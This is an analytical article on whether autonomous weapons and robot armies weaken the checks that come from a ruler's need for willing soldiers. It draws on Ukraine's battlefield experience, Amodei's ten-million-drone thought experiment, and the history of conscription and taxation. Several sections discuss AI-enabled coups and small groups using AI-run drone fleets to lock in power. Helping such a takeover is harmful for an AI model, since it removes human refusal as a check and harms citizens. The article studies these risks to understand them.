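# Armed robot forces and the political checks on war: whether autonomous armies make aggression easier to sustain

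## What the argument claims

An armed robot force is a military force in which uncrewed machines do much of the fighting, whether people steer them remotely or they act by themselves. No country has an army made up only of such machines, but armed drones have spread quickly. Axios' *Pentagon stares down "drone swarm" threat* (2024) reported that their use had surged around the world, that drones had changed the course of the war in Ukraine several times, and that Houthi militants were aiming them at ships.

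Constitutions, courts and elections help restrain a ruler's use of force, and so does the ruler's need for other people. Rulers have needed soldiers to enlist and obey, families to accept deaths, and workers to supply the army, and each of these groups could withhold its cooperation. A political check is anything a group can do or withhold that makes a leader's use of force harder or impossible. Several writers on AI now argue that armed robots weaken the checks that come from a ruler's need for people, and so leave a single leader or state freer to wage war abroad or use force at home.

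The argument has five steps:

1. A leader who wants to use force on a large scale needs many people to fight, to command and supply the fighters, and to bear the losses.
2. Those people can withhold what the leader needs. They can decline to serve, turn against the war, disobey orders or stop work.
3. Armed robots reduce the number of people the leader needs.
4. The power to withhold therefore shrinks.
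5. Aggression therefore becomes easier to start and easier to keep up.

Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims. Steps 4 and 5 are inferences, and both need further assumptions. Step 4 depends on the assumption that people have less leverage over a leader who needs fewer of them, which is not always true. If a force replaces 100,000 infantry with drones and 500 technicians, far fewer people can object, but each of them may be harder to replace, and a walkout by all 500 could ground the drones. However, a leader can choose, pay and watch 500 people much more easily than 100,000.

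Step 5 depends on the assumption that the prospect of refusal did hold leaders back in the past. It also needs a reason why aggression in particular should become easier, since a country under attack can use robots to replace missing soldiers just as its attacker can. The most plausible reason is that people are more willing to defend their own homes than to conquer someone else's. If so, the need for willing people constrained aggressors more than defenders, and removing it helps aggressors more. That is also an assumption, and governments that attack their neighbours commonly tell their people that they are defending themselves.

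Continuing a war also poses different problems from starting one. A leader starts a war on the basis of expected losses, but to continue it must answer for actual losses, tired troops and empty stores, and face an enemy who may have robots too. The political scientist Erik Gartzke has proposed a theory of automated war for this situation.

### War abroad and force at home

"Aggression" in step 5 covers both a war against another country and repression or a coup at home. In a war abroad, the people who can withhold service or support are mainly those who bear the losses: recruits, conscripts (people whom the state compels to serve), their families, and voters who tire of the deaths. At home, the government's side may lose hardly anyone, but soldiers or officers can stop the leader by declining an order, standing aside or changing sides. They have a particular reason to do so when the targets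 are their fellow citizens. The research group Forethought develops the domestic version of the argument in a report on AI-enabled coups, and Heather Roff makes a related argument about autonomous weapons.

Evidence about using an army abroad does not automatically apply to using it at home, or the reverse. Polls showing that voters turn against a war as their own soldiers die are weak evidence on whether a president could use the army to stay in office. An army that would refuse to fire on a crowd in its own capital may still fight foreigners without objecting.

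### Remotely operated and autonomous weapons

A remotely operated weapon is an uncrewed weapon that a person steers and fires from elsewhere. The familiar example is the small first-person-view drone used in the war in Ukraine. Its pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera feed and flies the drone into the target. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, put the price at $300 for the goggles and $500 for a drone that can destroy a $5 million tank.

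An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) write in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that a fully autonomous drone was likely first used in battle in Libya in March 2020, when a drone attacked retreating forces without human oversight. The word "likely" is needed because the description they quote, that the forces were "hunted down and remotely engaged", does not by itself establish whether a person picked the targets.

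Many weapons fall between these two definitions. The *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, distinguishes partially autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, from fully autonomous ones, which take people "out of the loop entirely" and automate both the choice of target and the attack. For the political argument, the important difference is that remote operation takes the soldier out of danger but still needs a person to fire the weapon, while full autonomy removes that person too.

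### Partial and full replacement

In partial replacement, robots reduce the number of people a force needs for fighting, but the force still depends on human operators, crews and suppliers. In full replacement, which no force has reached, machines do all the work of soldiers, including command and maintenance. Both terms describe whole forces rather than single weapons, so an army whose only weapons were autonomous drones would still count as partial replacement, because people would load, repair, move and launch them.

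The table sets out what would happen to each group's power if the argument is right. Its entries are predictions, not findings.

| Group, and what it can withhold | Remotely operated weapons | Autonomous weapons with human crews | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits and conscripts: service | The leader needs fewer | Fewer still | None |
| Families and voters: support as deaths rise | Fewer deaths in the force | Fewer again, though crews remain at risk | No deaths in the force; civilians can still die |
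| Soldiers and officers: obedience | Operators can refuse to fire | Nobody can refuse at the moment of attack; commanders and crews still can | Nobody in the force can refuse |
| Workers, taxpayers and suppliers: labour and money | Still necessary | Still necessary | Still necessary, unless machines run the factories too |

The checks would fail at different stages of automation. Public concern about a country's own dead could weaken with remotely operated weapons, which armies already have. The need for obedience would last much longer, and the need for labour behind the front would remain even after robots had replaced every soldier. Drone strikes by pilots at a distant base may therefore be good evidence on whether leaders act more freely when their own people are safe, but they do not show that a leader can do without obedient people, because a pilot had to agree to carry out each strike.

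### An early statement

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's survey of AI dangers, written for a wide audience, covers both directions of the argument in separate chapters. On war abroad, they reason that leaders do not send troops into battle lightly. Autonomous weapons would let an aggressive state attack without risking its soldiers' lives, so its leaders would face less scrutiny at home. Public support for a war tends to fall as it drags on and casualties mount. Without the prospect of "body bags returning home", leaders would be free of "a primary barrier to engaging in warfare", and conflict could become more likely.

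Hendrycks and colleagues grant that remotely operated weapons already give the attacker's soldiers the same protection as autonomous ones. They think autonomy adds scale, because remotely operated weapons need human operators and are vulnerable to jamming. Their argument about casualties therefore does not depend on autonomy, and one can test it on past wars.

The passage, a single paragraph, uses evidence about public support for wars already under way to draw a conclusion about the decision to go to war. That conclusion could follow if leaders foresee and fear a later loss of support, but this is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

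They write more about officials than about soldiers when they discuss force at home. They say AI could let a totalitarian government watch and control a population without needing millions of citizens willing to serve as officials. Autonomous weapons, combined with surveillance and persuasive AI, could allow a small group to lock in its control, perhaps permanently. They add that such regimes have often fallen at moments of weakness, like the death of a dictator, and that AI systems would make these moments rarer because they are hard to "kill".

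Some other dangers in the survey are unrelated to political checks. Automated systems could retaliate against a false alarm before anyone has time to intervene, and rapid change in weapons could lead a state to misjudge its chances of victory. Both would make war more likely even if soldiers and citizens kept every power they now have, so neither supports the five steps.

### Amodei's army of ten million drones

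Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is mainly concerned with the concentration of power in a few hands. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), discusses the risks of what he calls powerful AI, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work alone for days or weeks, run as millions of copies and control existing robots through a computer. He thought it might be only one or two years away, or considerably further, and wrote that nothing in the essay was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* lists "a swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" among the essay's troubling ideas. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Amodei counts such swarms among four tools that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens,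 and fears that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". Copies of powerful AI could also do the planning and coordination that now occupy large numbers of officers, which better drones alone could not do and which fully replacing human forces would require.

In an interview on 27 February 2026, transcribed in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei asks the interviewer to suppose "an army of 10 million drones" coordinated by one person or a few. He says that armies of human soldiers have a chain of accountability which assumes that people use their common sense, and that a drone army would require a conversation about "who is holding the button and who can say no". A week later, Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reported the same warning, without naming the occasion,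 and contrasted the drones with soldiers who can question unlawful commands. The blog plawiuk (2026) reproduces remarks in which he applies the point to the constitution, whose protections in the military depend on "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders".

A scenario in which one person controls ten million drones assumes that machines have replaced all, or nearly all, human personnel. If each drone in the air needed its own pilot, flying the whole fleet would take ten million pilots. DroneXL imagines one person at a laptop guiding hundreds of drones with the help of AI. At 500 drones per person, the fleet would still need 20,000 operators, any of whom could refuse, plus mechanics.

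Amodei told CBS News that he was not categorically against such weapons, because adversaries may come to have them. In the essay, as quoted by the newsletter Nonzero, he grants that they have "legitimate uses in defending democracy". He also objects that present AI systems are too unreliable and might shoot civilians or their own side. Progress could answer this separate objection but make the political problem worse, because a perfectly reliable drone army would carry out every order.

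Amodei has a stake in the debate. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and that critics accuse the company of fearmongering. CNAS's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2026) refers to reports that the American military used the company's technology at the start of the war in Iran. The CBS interview took place hours after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, in a dispute over its refusal to allow domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump had also ordered the federal government to stop working with the company. Amodei was therefore defending a business decision as well as a political view, and a warning about how much power AI could give a leader may also advertise AI. These interests don't make his reasoning wrong. The drone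 army is a thought experiment, though, so the strength of his argument depends on facts about soldiers and leaders that have to come from other sources.

Some versions of the claim are looser. Huffman's (2026) blog post *That is an Interesting Way to Look at AI* reposts a commentary that traces every check on power in history to the ability of armed people to refuse, and predicts that drones would end revolution for good. The five steps require only that refusal has stopped some leaders some of the time. Alongside Amodei's warning, Business Today reports the view of unnamed experts that autonomous weapons could make war less politically damaging. That view concerns war abroad, and one leader's control of a drone army would not establish it.

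### Tests for the argument

Cases in which leaders avoided, shortened or lost wars because people withheld their cooperation, or in which an army's refusal to obey decided an uprising or a coup, would be better evidence that the political check restrained leaders than a list of mutinies and anti-war movements. Such a list cannot settle the question, because many rulers raised mass armies and kept fighting despite enormous losses.

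If a political check did restrain war, robots might remove it, weaken it or move it to other people, such as drone operators, software engineers or factory workers. The effect may differ from one check to another. For example, a leader might escape the anger of bereaved families but become more dependent on a few thousand specialists.

Finally, foreign retaliation, the expense of the machines or a legal rule on who may order their use could each partly restrain the leader once the old check has gone. Amodei told CBS News that setting such limits is Congress's job in the long run, but that Congress is slow. A law would replace the old check only if someone could enforce it against the person in command of the drones.

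## How many people an armed robot force still needs

The ongoing war in Ukraine is the main case that can help test the argument's third step, that armed robots reduce the number of people a leader needs. Ukraine's army now uses aerial drones and ground robots (small uncrewed vehicles on wheels or tracks) for work in which it lost many soldiers earlier in the war. The number of people who keep those machines running is harder to establish, because armies publish counts of missions and hits more readily than counts of crews.

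### An army short of soldiers

In February 2026, four years into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian frontline units often had only 50 to 60% of the soldiers they were supposed to have, and some had 30%, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’*. In some sectors, no more than 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Analysts put the army's shortfall at 300,000 people.

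Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, told CNN in January 2026 that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and around 2 million men were evading mobilisation, the wartime call-up. His figures are round numbers. Soldiers who leave their units may be exhausted rather than opposed to the war, but the army has to manage without them in either case.

Ukraine is making huge strides with ground robots "in part because they have struggled to get infantry numbers" to the front, according to *Ukraine and Russia*, a comment published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The danger of the battlefield is another reason. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that small Russian attack drones now cover the strip along the front, known as the kill zone, so densely that ordinary vehicles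 can hardly deliver supplies or collect the wounded. Russia, which recruits more soldiers than Ukraine, uses ground robots too, and Ukraine claims to have hit thousands of them. Ukraine would therefore probably send robots into the kill zone even if it had all the soldiers it wanted. The shortage of infantry better explains why its commanders also want robots to take over infantry positions.

This record fits part of the argument, since many people withheld their service and the state turned to machines that made their absence matter less. But Ukraine is defending itself, and the argument depends on people fighting more willingly for their own homes than for conquest. That two million people evaded service in a defensive war suggests that this willingness has limits, at least after years of heavy losses, and that defenders also gain from needing fewer people. The robots did not end the call-up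 either. Ukraine took in 25,000 to 27,000 people a month in 2025, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky, as reported in Defense News' *No tenemos infantería*, a reprint of Livingstone's article.

### What the machines do

The table shows how Ukraine's forces divided the work between people and machines in 2026.

| Task | Who or what does it | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Drones with operators | Watch the video, search buildings |
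| Striking | Drones with operators; some can finish an attack alone | Arm and launch the drones, pick most targets |
| Supply | Ground robots with operators, for most loads in some units | Load, steer and repair |
| Evacuating the wounded | Ground robots with operators, where vehicles cannot go | Give medical care, steer |
| Clearing mines | Ground robots with operators, alongside engineers | Clear what the robots leave |
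| Assault | Robots with operators first, then infantry; hardly ever robots without infantry | Clear trenches and buildings |
| Holding ground | Drones, mines and artillery between positions; robots with operators at a few positions | Occupy the ground, find infiltrators |

Machines have already displaced much of the human work in striking targets. By the end of 2025, drones accounted for more than 80% of the targets that Ukraine's forces destroyed, with 819,737 hits confirmed on video that year, according to Defense News. Striking is also the task closest to full autonomy. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout drones can recognise 64 categories of military equipment and continue an attack after losing contact with their operators. It also reports that Russia's V2U, a drone that explodes on its target, identifies targets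 without an operator.

Supply by ground robot has grown fastest. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to a monthly series in Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026). The October missions averaged about a thousand a day along a front of some 1,200 kilometres. Most were simple supply runs. The ministry's *Machines instead of people* (2026) says a robot carries 200 to 300 kilograms under fire. TechRadar's *UGVs are the new future of warfare* estimates that a soldier on foot carries about 20 kilograms over any distance. One robot trip can therefore replace ten or more soldiers' loads.

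Units earn points for each mission that they can spend on equipment, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping, although the ministry says it verifies each mission through its battlefield software. Commanders also describe a large change. Commanders in the 28th Brigade told Defense News that robots handled 70% of its frontline supply. In November a battalion commander put the share for the Third Army Corps, one of Ukraine's best formations, at about 80%, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026).

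Assaults still depend heavily on infantry. According to the Washington Monthly, the Khartia brigade attacked Russian troops north of Kharkiv in December 2024 with dozens of ground and aerial machines and no soldiers on the battlefield. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a similar attack, nearly two years later, that Russian drones defeated. Axe thinks the defeat won't matter much, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack could succeed. That is possible, but Russia can also build more drones.

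A mixed force did better in Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive by the Third Army Corps that ended in October 2026. Robots with machine guns attacked Russian positions while other robots cleared mines. Small teams of elite soldiers then moved forward under drone cover. The operation regained 277 square kilometres, according to *Operation Vivaldi*, a Reuters dispatch in The Straits Times. That is less than 0.2% of the territory Russia occupied, but the operation also broke up an attempt to encircle the city of Sloviansk.

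The saving in human work was greatest in mine clearing. The corps said that its robots cleared 30 kilometres of routes in two nights, which would have taken two companies of engineers a week, according to Censor.NET's *3rd Army Corps was first in world to use remote-controlled demining vehicles*. But soldiers still had to ride in and hold the ground, as Axe wrote in *Armored assaults aren't dead* (2026). The analyst Rob Lee told Reuters that the area had fewer drones than some other parts of the front, so the same method might fail elsewhere.

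### Whether robots can hold ground

To hold ground, a force must keep enemy soldiers out and find any who slip through and hide. Drones, mines and artillery can kill soldiers who try to cross a field, and a commander with the call sign "Kil" has described areas in the 12th Azov Brigade's sector with "absolutely no Ukrainian infantry", according to Defense News. Finding hidden soldiers is much harder to do with machines. A deputy commander in the Third Army Corps told Reuters, in *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, that ground robots struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can.

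A robot with a heavy machine gun, the Droid TW 12.7, held a single position against Russian attacks for almost six weeks without a permanent infantry presence, according to Главред's *Третину піхоти можуть вивести з фронту* (2026). People steered it remotely throughout. *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators used three aerial drones and two armed ground robots to kill five Russian soldiers hiding in a few small buildings near Dobropillya, behind Ukrainian lines. No Ukrainian infantry took part.

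Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at RUSI, told Noone that Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, made operations like this one possible. Ordinary radio links are easier to jam. But he called Starlink "not impervious" and said Russia was working with China on ways to block it. The security of a position held by a robot therefore depends on the robot's connection. Tollast expects Ukraine to respond by working on autonomous ground robots and to "probably crack the problem at scale". Noone adds that even the best machine vision has trouble with the churned-up ground between the lines. Tollast did not say whether robots could hold a front without infantry.

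According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, drones "have proven less useful in taking and holding ground" than in finding exposed people and vehicles. Jesse Nuese, a former American paratrooper, told Defense News that uncrewed systems "cannot hold ground alone". He co-founded a company that transfers technology between Ukraine and the United States, so he has little commercial reason to understate what the machines can do. The evidence suggests that robots let a few soldiers hold a longer stretch of front, but it does not show that robots can hold it without any soldiers there.

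### The plan to withdraw a third of the infantry

In March 2026 Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, then commander of the Third Army Corps, made the best-known forecast of how many infantrymen machines could replace. He said new technology could let the army pull up to 30% of its infantrymen back from the line of contact within the year, and that the share could later reach 80%, according to the English version in Dagens (2026). He also said machines could not completely replace people on the battlefield, because infantry is more versatile. A month later he gave a lower long-term figure of up to half the infantry, according to Главред's *Забрати третину піхоти з фронту*.

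The corps adopted the 30% figure as a target but gave different dates for reaching it. Biletskyi's deputy, Maksym Zhorin, named autumn 2026 in 24 Канал's *НРК до осені мають замінити 30% людей на фронті* (2026). An adviser to Biletskyi named the end of the year in online.ua's *The Third Army Corps plans to replace part of the NRK infantry*. In September, Reuters reported that the corps still wanted to replace about a third of the frontline troops by the end of the year. Reuters' November account of Vivaldi gave no figure for how many infantrymen had left the line. By autumn, the corps had shown that it could use far more robots than before for attacks and supply, but not that it had met the target.

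Even a published percentage could mislead. If a brigade has half its soldiers and robots take over a third of the infantry's work, the robots may only be filling empty places rather than replacing soldiers. Officers and reporters also switch between the share of infantrymen and the share of infantry tasks. Biletskyi told Reuters that infantry now performs 10% of the tasks it did before drones became a constant threat. That does not mean the army needs only a tenth of its infantry, because a few tasks that machines cannot do may require a soldier to stay at the position all day.

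Biletskyi has since taken command of three corps covering 26% of the front, according to Censor.NET's *Dmytro Rohoziuk becomes new commander of Third Army Corps, says Biletskyi*. He can now try his methods on a larger scale, but he complained that his new command has no units of its own, whereas his old corps had 18, including a drone regiment.

National plans are larger. Zelensky told Ukraine's arms industry to supply at least 50,000 ground robots, according to ForUA's *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* (2026). Noone put the existing fleet at several thousand in August. CEPA's *Ukraine's drone war comes down to earth*, using prices from the Ukrainian maker DevDroid, puts the cost of a ground robot at about $30,000, or $50,000 with a machine gun. At the lower price, 50,000 robots would cost $1.5 billion, not counting replacements for losses. CEPA also reports that more than 280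 Ukrainian companies are developing ground robots and that production rose by 488% in 2025. This is evidence that the industry can expand, but the 50,000 remained a target.

### The people behind each machine

A simple calculation shows how many operators a robot force might need. The figures are assumptions chosen for illustration. Suppose a commander wants 1,000 machines in action at every hour of the day, and only a third of the fleet is available at any time because the rest are charging, under repair or travelling. The force then needs 3,000 machines. If each active machine has one operator, and operators work in three shifts, it also needs 3,000 operators. In general:

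- machines owned = machines in action ÷ share available
- operators = machines in action × number of shifts ÷ machines per operator

If one operator supervises ten machines, each shift needs 100 operators and the whole force needs 300. But the force still needs 3,000 machines, and people have to repair, arm, load and launch them. The next table adds these support workers, using an invented ratio of one for every two machines.

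| Machines per operator | Operators, all shifts | Support staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 300 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 200 | 15 | 1,500 | 1,515 |

Moving from one machine per operator to ten cuts the number of operators by 90% but total staff by only 60%. After that, better software reduces staff only slightly, because nearly everyone left is in support. Further large reductions would have to come from machines that break down less often or that other machines can repair and load. These estimates depend heavily on the support ratio, for which there is no good public figure.

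A robot force with one operator per machine may need as many people as the infantry it replaces. Running 1,000 machines around the clock could take 3,000 operators in shifts, but keeping 1,000 infantrymen in position around the clock could also take 3,000 soldiers in rotation. In that case fewer people would be in danger and fewer would die, but the leader would still have to recruit and command just as many. The number falls only if each machine does the work of several soldiers or each operator controls several machines.

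Ukraine's forces have begun to do both. Defense News describes a pilot who switches between three drones, sending one into a trench while the other two circle and wait. "Phoenix", the operational head of the drone unit Lazar's Group, claimed while asking for money that the number would already be ten "with more funding". Vision of Humanity reports a demonstration in which one operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones, but operators in a demonstration do not have to cope with jamming, losses and targets that hide. At Ukraine's present ratio of three drones per pilot, Amodei's imagined army of ten million drones would need more than three million pilots on duty at once.

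Lazar's Group, which has about 1,700 people, also gives some idea of the staff behind the pilots. Its commanders station a ground crew every 10 kilometres along the front and a reconnaissance team every 20, with pilots and crews for anti-aircraft drones in between. At that spacing, the whole front would need about 120 ground crews and 60 reconnaissance teams on duty, plus the pilots and reliefs for everyone. This is a rough extrapolation from one elite unit, but even a dense network of drones would have far fewer people near the front than a traditional infantry line.

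Oleg Fedoryshyn, head of research and design at DevDroid, told TechRadar that an operator can sit safely 50 kilometres from a ground robot and hand over to a colleague at the end of a shift. Mechanics are often closer. Reuters correspondents visiting the Third Army Corps found one preparing explosive-carrying robots in a cramped workshop near the front. In the winter of 2026, temperatures of minus 20 degrees Celsius iced over drones' cameras and killed their batteries in flight, and crews smeared the airframes with lard so the drones could take off. A robot force needs people who can improvise like this, and an army may find them harder to replace than pilots.

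*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, offers a general explanation for the size of the support staff. It argues that new technology creates work as well as replacing jobs, as cars created a need for roads and repair shops, and it predicts that armies that adopt AI will become more complex organisations. Ukraine's experience partly supports this. The number of its units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 by June 2026, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026), and each of those units needs somebody to steer and maintain the machines. But the new work does not have to cancel out the saving in people, because a crew that moves a quarter of a tonne per trip may still be much smaller than the carrying party it replaces.

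A robot force depends partly on people outside the army. During Vivaldi, Ukraine directed many of its strike drones through Starshield, the military version of Starlink. In October, when the operation was largely over, Ukraine said that its use of the service had suddenly been limited, and it was unclear who had ordered this. Ukraine had no workable alternative. A remotely operated robot may stop when it loses its satellite link, whereas an infantry company can keep fighting for a while without one. Replacing soldiers with robots had therefore given a foreign firm, or whoever could give it orders, some power over Ukraine's operations. Factories and their component suppliers have similar power.

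### Russia, China and the United States

Russia has fielded ground robots in large numbers, though most of the public figures come from Ukraine. In September, the Ukrainian defence ministry said in *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) that its country's drones had struck more than 3,000 of them since the start of the year, including over 500 in August. Vivdych (2026) noted in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that the claim for the year had passed 4,000 by late November, yet the Ukrainian General Staff's tally for the whole war since 2022 was only 3,213. The two counts may use different definitions, since a drone can hit a robot without destroying it, or one of them may be wrong. Ukraine also claims that these losses force Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. If so, an army that loses robots faster than it can replace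 them needs people again, and a leader who relied on the robots would have to find those people at short notice.

China's main advantage is its industry. Its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States, and Chinese firms had close to 90% of the world market for humanoid robots in 2025. Vision of Humanity takes these figures from Andreas Urbanski, a guest contributor to RUSI who has worked in military hardware production at Airbus. Urbanski expects a shrinking population to make fighting machines necessary for China, and Vision of Humanity says China is training robots for combat in dedicated centres. But industrial robots are not built for combat, and China's army has not fought a war since 1979. The figures indicate how many military robots China might be able to build, but they don't measure how many soldiers it has replaced.

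The clearest American example of automation in combat, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, does staff work rather than infantry work. It uses computer vision to find targets in satellite images. Vision of Humanity reports that the system's contracts with the software company Palantir had reached about $1.3 billion by May 2025. It also reports that American forces cut a process that had taken hours or days to seconds during their campaign against Iran, and carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. Software of this kind could reduce the number of analysts and planners behind each strike, whereas drones at the front do not. But the speed of the campaign does not show how many people it required.

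## Conscription as a bargain between rulers and the ruled

A ruler who needs a large army can force people to serve, pay them, or give them something they value enough to fight for. Force can raise a large army, but resentful conscripts may fight badly, and catching those who run away takes police and officials. Pay works well for small armies but becomes expensive for large ones. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, governments that wanted millions of soldiers therefore often combined compulsion with concessions, such as the vote, pensions or heavier taxes on the rich. If rulers made these concessions because they needed soldiers, a ruler with robots has less reason to make them and may find it easier to withdraw them.

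### How many serve, and whether they consent

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski made this idea measurable in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His military participation ratio is the share of a population that serves in the armed forces or that the state mobilises for them. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) puts the ratio in the First World War at 13% in Britain, which mobilised 6.2 million men, and roughly 20% in Germany and France. Andreski expected societies with a high ratio to be more equal, because a ruling group that depends on many armed people has to share more with them. He thought the "passive resistance of the masses" was most dangerous to rulers when the state was fighting for survival.

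The ratio reflects how many soldiers there are, but not whether they could have refused. It can be the same for a citizen militia and an army of terrified conscripts, although the militia has far more leverage over its government.

Margaret Levi, a political scientist, studied that difference in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), which compares how several democracies raised armies over two centuries. In Levi's account, people's willingness to risk their lives in military service depends on whether they trust the government to keep its promises and treat them fairly, and whether they believe others are doing their share. Fear of punishment matters too, but no government has the means to chase everyone who refuses. Her account helps explain why governments gave up the rules that let rich men pay for a substitute, since those rules were plainly unfair.

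Canada and Australia show both the strength and the limits of this consent. In 1942 the Canadian government asked voters to release it from a promise not to send conscripts overseas. English-speaking Canada agreed by a wide margin, but more than 70% of voters in Quebec refused, and the government put off sending conscripts until late 1944. Australian voters rejected conscription for overseas service twice, in 1916 and 1917, but Australia went on fighting in France with volunteers.

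### A model of war and democracy

Ticchi and Vindigni, two economists, turned the bargain into a mathematical model. A rich minority governs, and a poorer majority does the fighting. Wars break out at random. In each war, every citizen chooses whether to fight hard, at a personal cost, or to shirk. The country wins only if enough of them fight hard, and if it loses, the enemy takes a fixed share of everyone's income for good. The government catches some of the shirkers and cuts them off from all future public payments. A citizen therefore fights hard only if:

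- chance of getting caught × present value of the future payments at stake ≥ cost of fighting hard

If the rich pay nothing, the left side is zero and nobody fights. So the rich have to promise payments, and the citizens have to believe them. The promise is hard to believe because the payments must continue through long periods of peace, when the rich would prefer to stop. The citizens' only punishment is to shirk in the next war, which may be decades away.

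Giving citizens the vote solves this problem. Ticchi and Vindigni assume that another war is especially likely just after one ends, so the rich still need soldiers then and have good reason to keep a wartime promise of democracy. Once the majority can vote, it sets taxes and payments itself, and the rich can't cancel them when the danger passes.

An example with invented numbers shows when each promise is believable. Suppose full redistribution would cost the rich 30% of their income a year, and they value each year's income 5% less than the previous year's. The chance of war is one in two in the year after a war and one in twenty in any later year of peace. Under the model, the rich will then keep a promise of the vote if defeat would cost them at least 45% of their income, but will keep a promise of equally large payments without the vote only if defeat would cost them at least 65%. If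 soldiers accept nothing less than full redistribution, the rich concede nothing when the loss from defeat is below 45%, grant the vote when it is between 45% and 65%, and can keep power by making payments when it is above 65%.

Democracy is therefore most likely under a moderate threat. Ticchi and Vindigni use this result to explain why Prussia, exposed on all sides, gave its people social reforms but not political power, while Britain and the United States, protected by water, extended the vote. They attribute the weakness of democracy in Latin America to the region's lack of mass wars. But they have no independent measure of how much each country's elite expected to lose from defeat, so the theory can be fitted to many outcomes after the fact. France is hard to reconcile with the theory because it shared a border with Germany and faced a comparable danger, yet had given all men the vote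 in 1848.

Two assumptions limit how far Ticchi and Vindigni's model applies to robots. They stress that it covers only mass armies, and it treats democracy as permanent because they rule out a coup by the rich. The model can explain why a ruler who needs soldiers would grant the vote, but not predict whether a ruler who no longer needed them could take the vote away.

### Taxes on the rich

The best measurements of the bargain concern taxes, which governments have recorded for two centuries. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) compared top income tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013, using five-year periods and allowing for trends common to all countries. Top rates were 15 to 17 percentage points higher in periods that followed mass mobilisation than in those that did not, depending on the statistical method. Giving all men the vote made no clear difference. Juliana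 Londoño Vélez, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), also traces progressive taxation to war rather than democracy. She defines mass mobilisation as a war in which more than 2% of the population served.

In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage examined inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000 and again found strong evidence that mobilisation affected them, but little evidence that the vote did.

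British figures suggest that wartime taxes did more than rise for everyone. The table gives all taxes as a percentage of income.

| Annual income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 19.1 |
| £1,000 | 5.2 | 16.9 | 11.8 | 32.2 |
| £10,000 | 8.0 | 42.5 | 39.1 | 68.3 |
| £50,000 | 8.4 | 50.6 | 56.7 | 90.7 |

A person with an income of £100 paid nearly twice as large a share of it in tax in 1918 as in 1913, and a person with an income of £10,000 paid more than five times as large a share. Two decades later, in peacetime, the rich were still paying most of the increase.

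Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to the argument that if the state takes poor men's lives, it is only fair that it also takes rich men's money. In Canada, the finance minister rejected an income tax as late as April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, trade unions and the left called for the "conscription of wealth", and an income tax bill followed in July.

Scheve and Stasavage argue that the countries most desperate for money were not the ones that taxed the rich, which counts against the explanation that governments taxed them because wars are expensive and the rich have money. In *The Costs of War*, Tchaouchev (2025) tests the fairness argument in another way. War debt burdened all of Britain, but deaths fell unevenly, so he located the home addresses of 839,626 British war dead and calculated the death rate of conscripts in 509 constituencies in England and Wales.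 In the elections of 1918 to 1935, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote for each additional percentage point in that rate. Members of Parliament from places with heavy losses were also more likely to support progressive taxes in 424 recorded votes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives.

The study is better evidence for a fairness motive than a comparison of countries would be, though Tchaouchev accepts that the need for money probably also mattered. He also cites research on Germany which found that areas with heavier losses voted more for the extreme right. Bereaved communities in both Britain and Germany punished the established parties, but this helped produce a fairer tax system only in Britain.

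None of these concessions ended a war. Governments made them to keep the public behind the fighting, and the higher taxes helped to pay for it. The tax evidence therefore indicates that people had power over the terms on which they fought. It does not show whether they could have stopped their governments from fighting.

### The vote, from Athens to 1918

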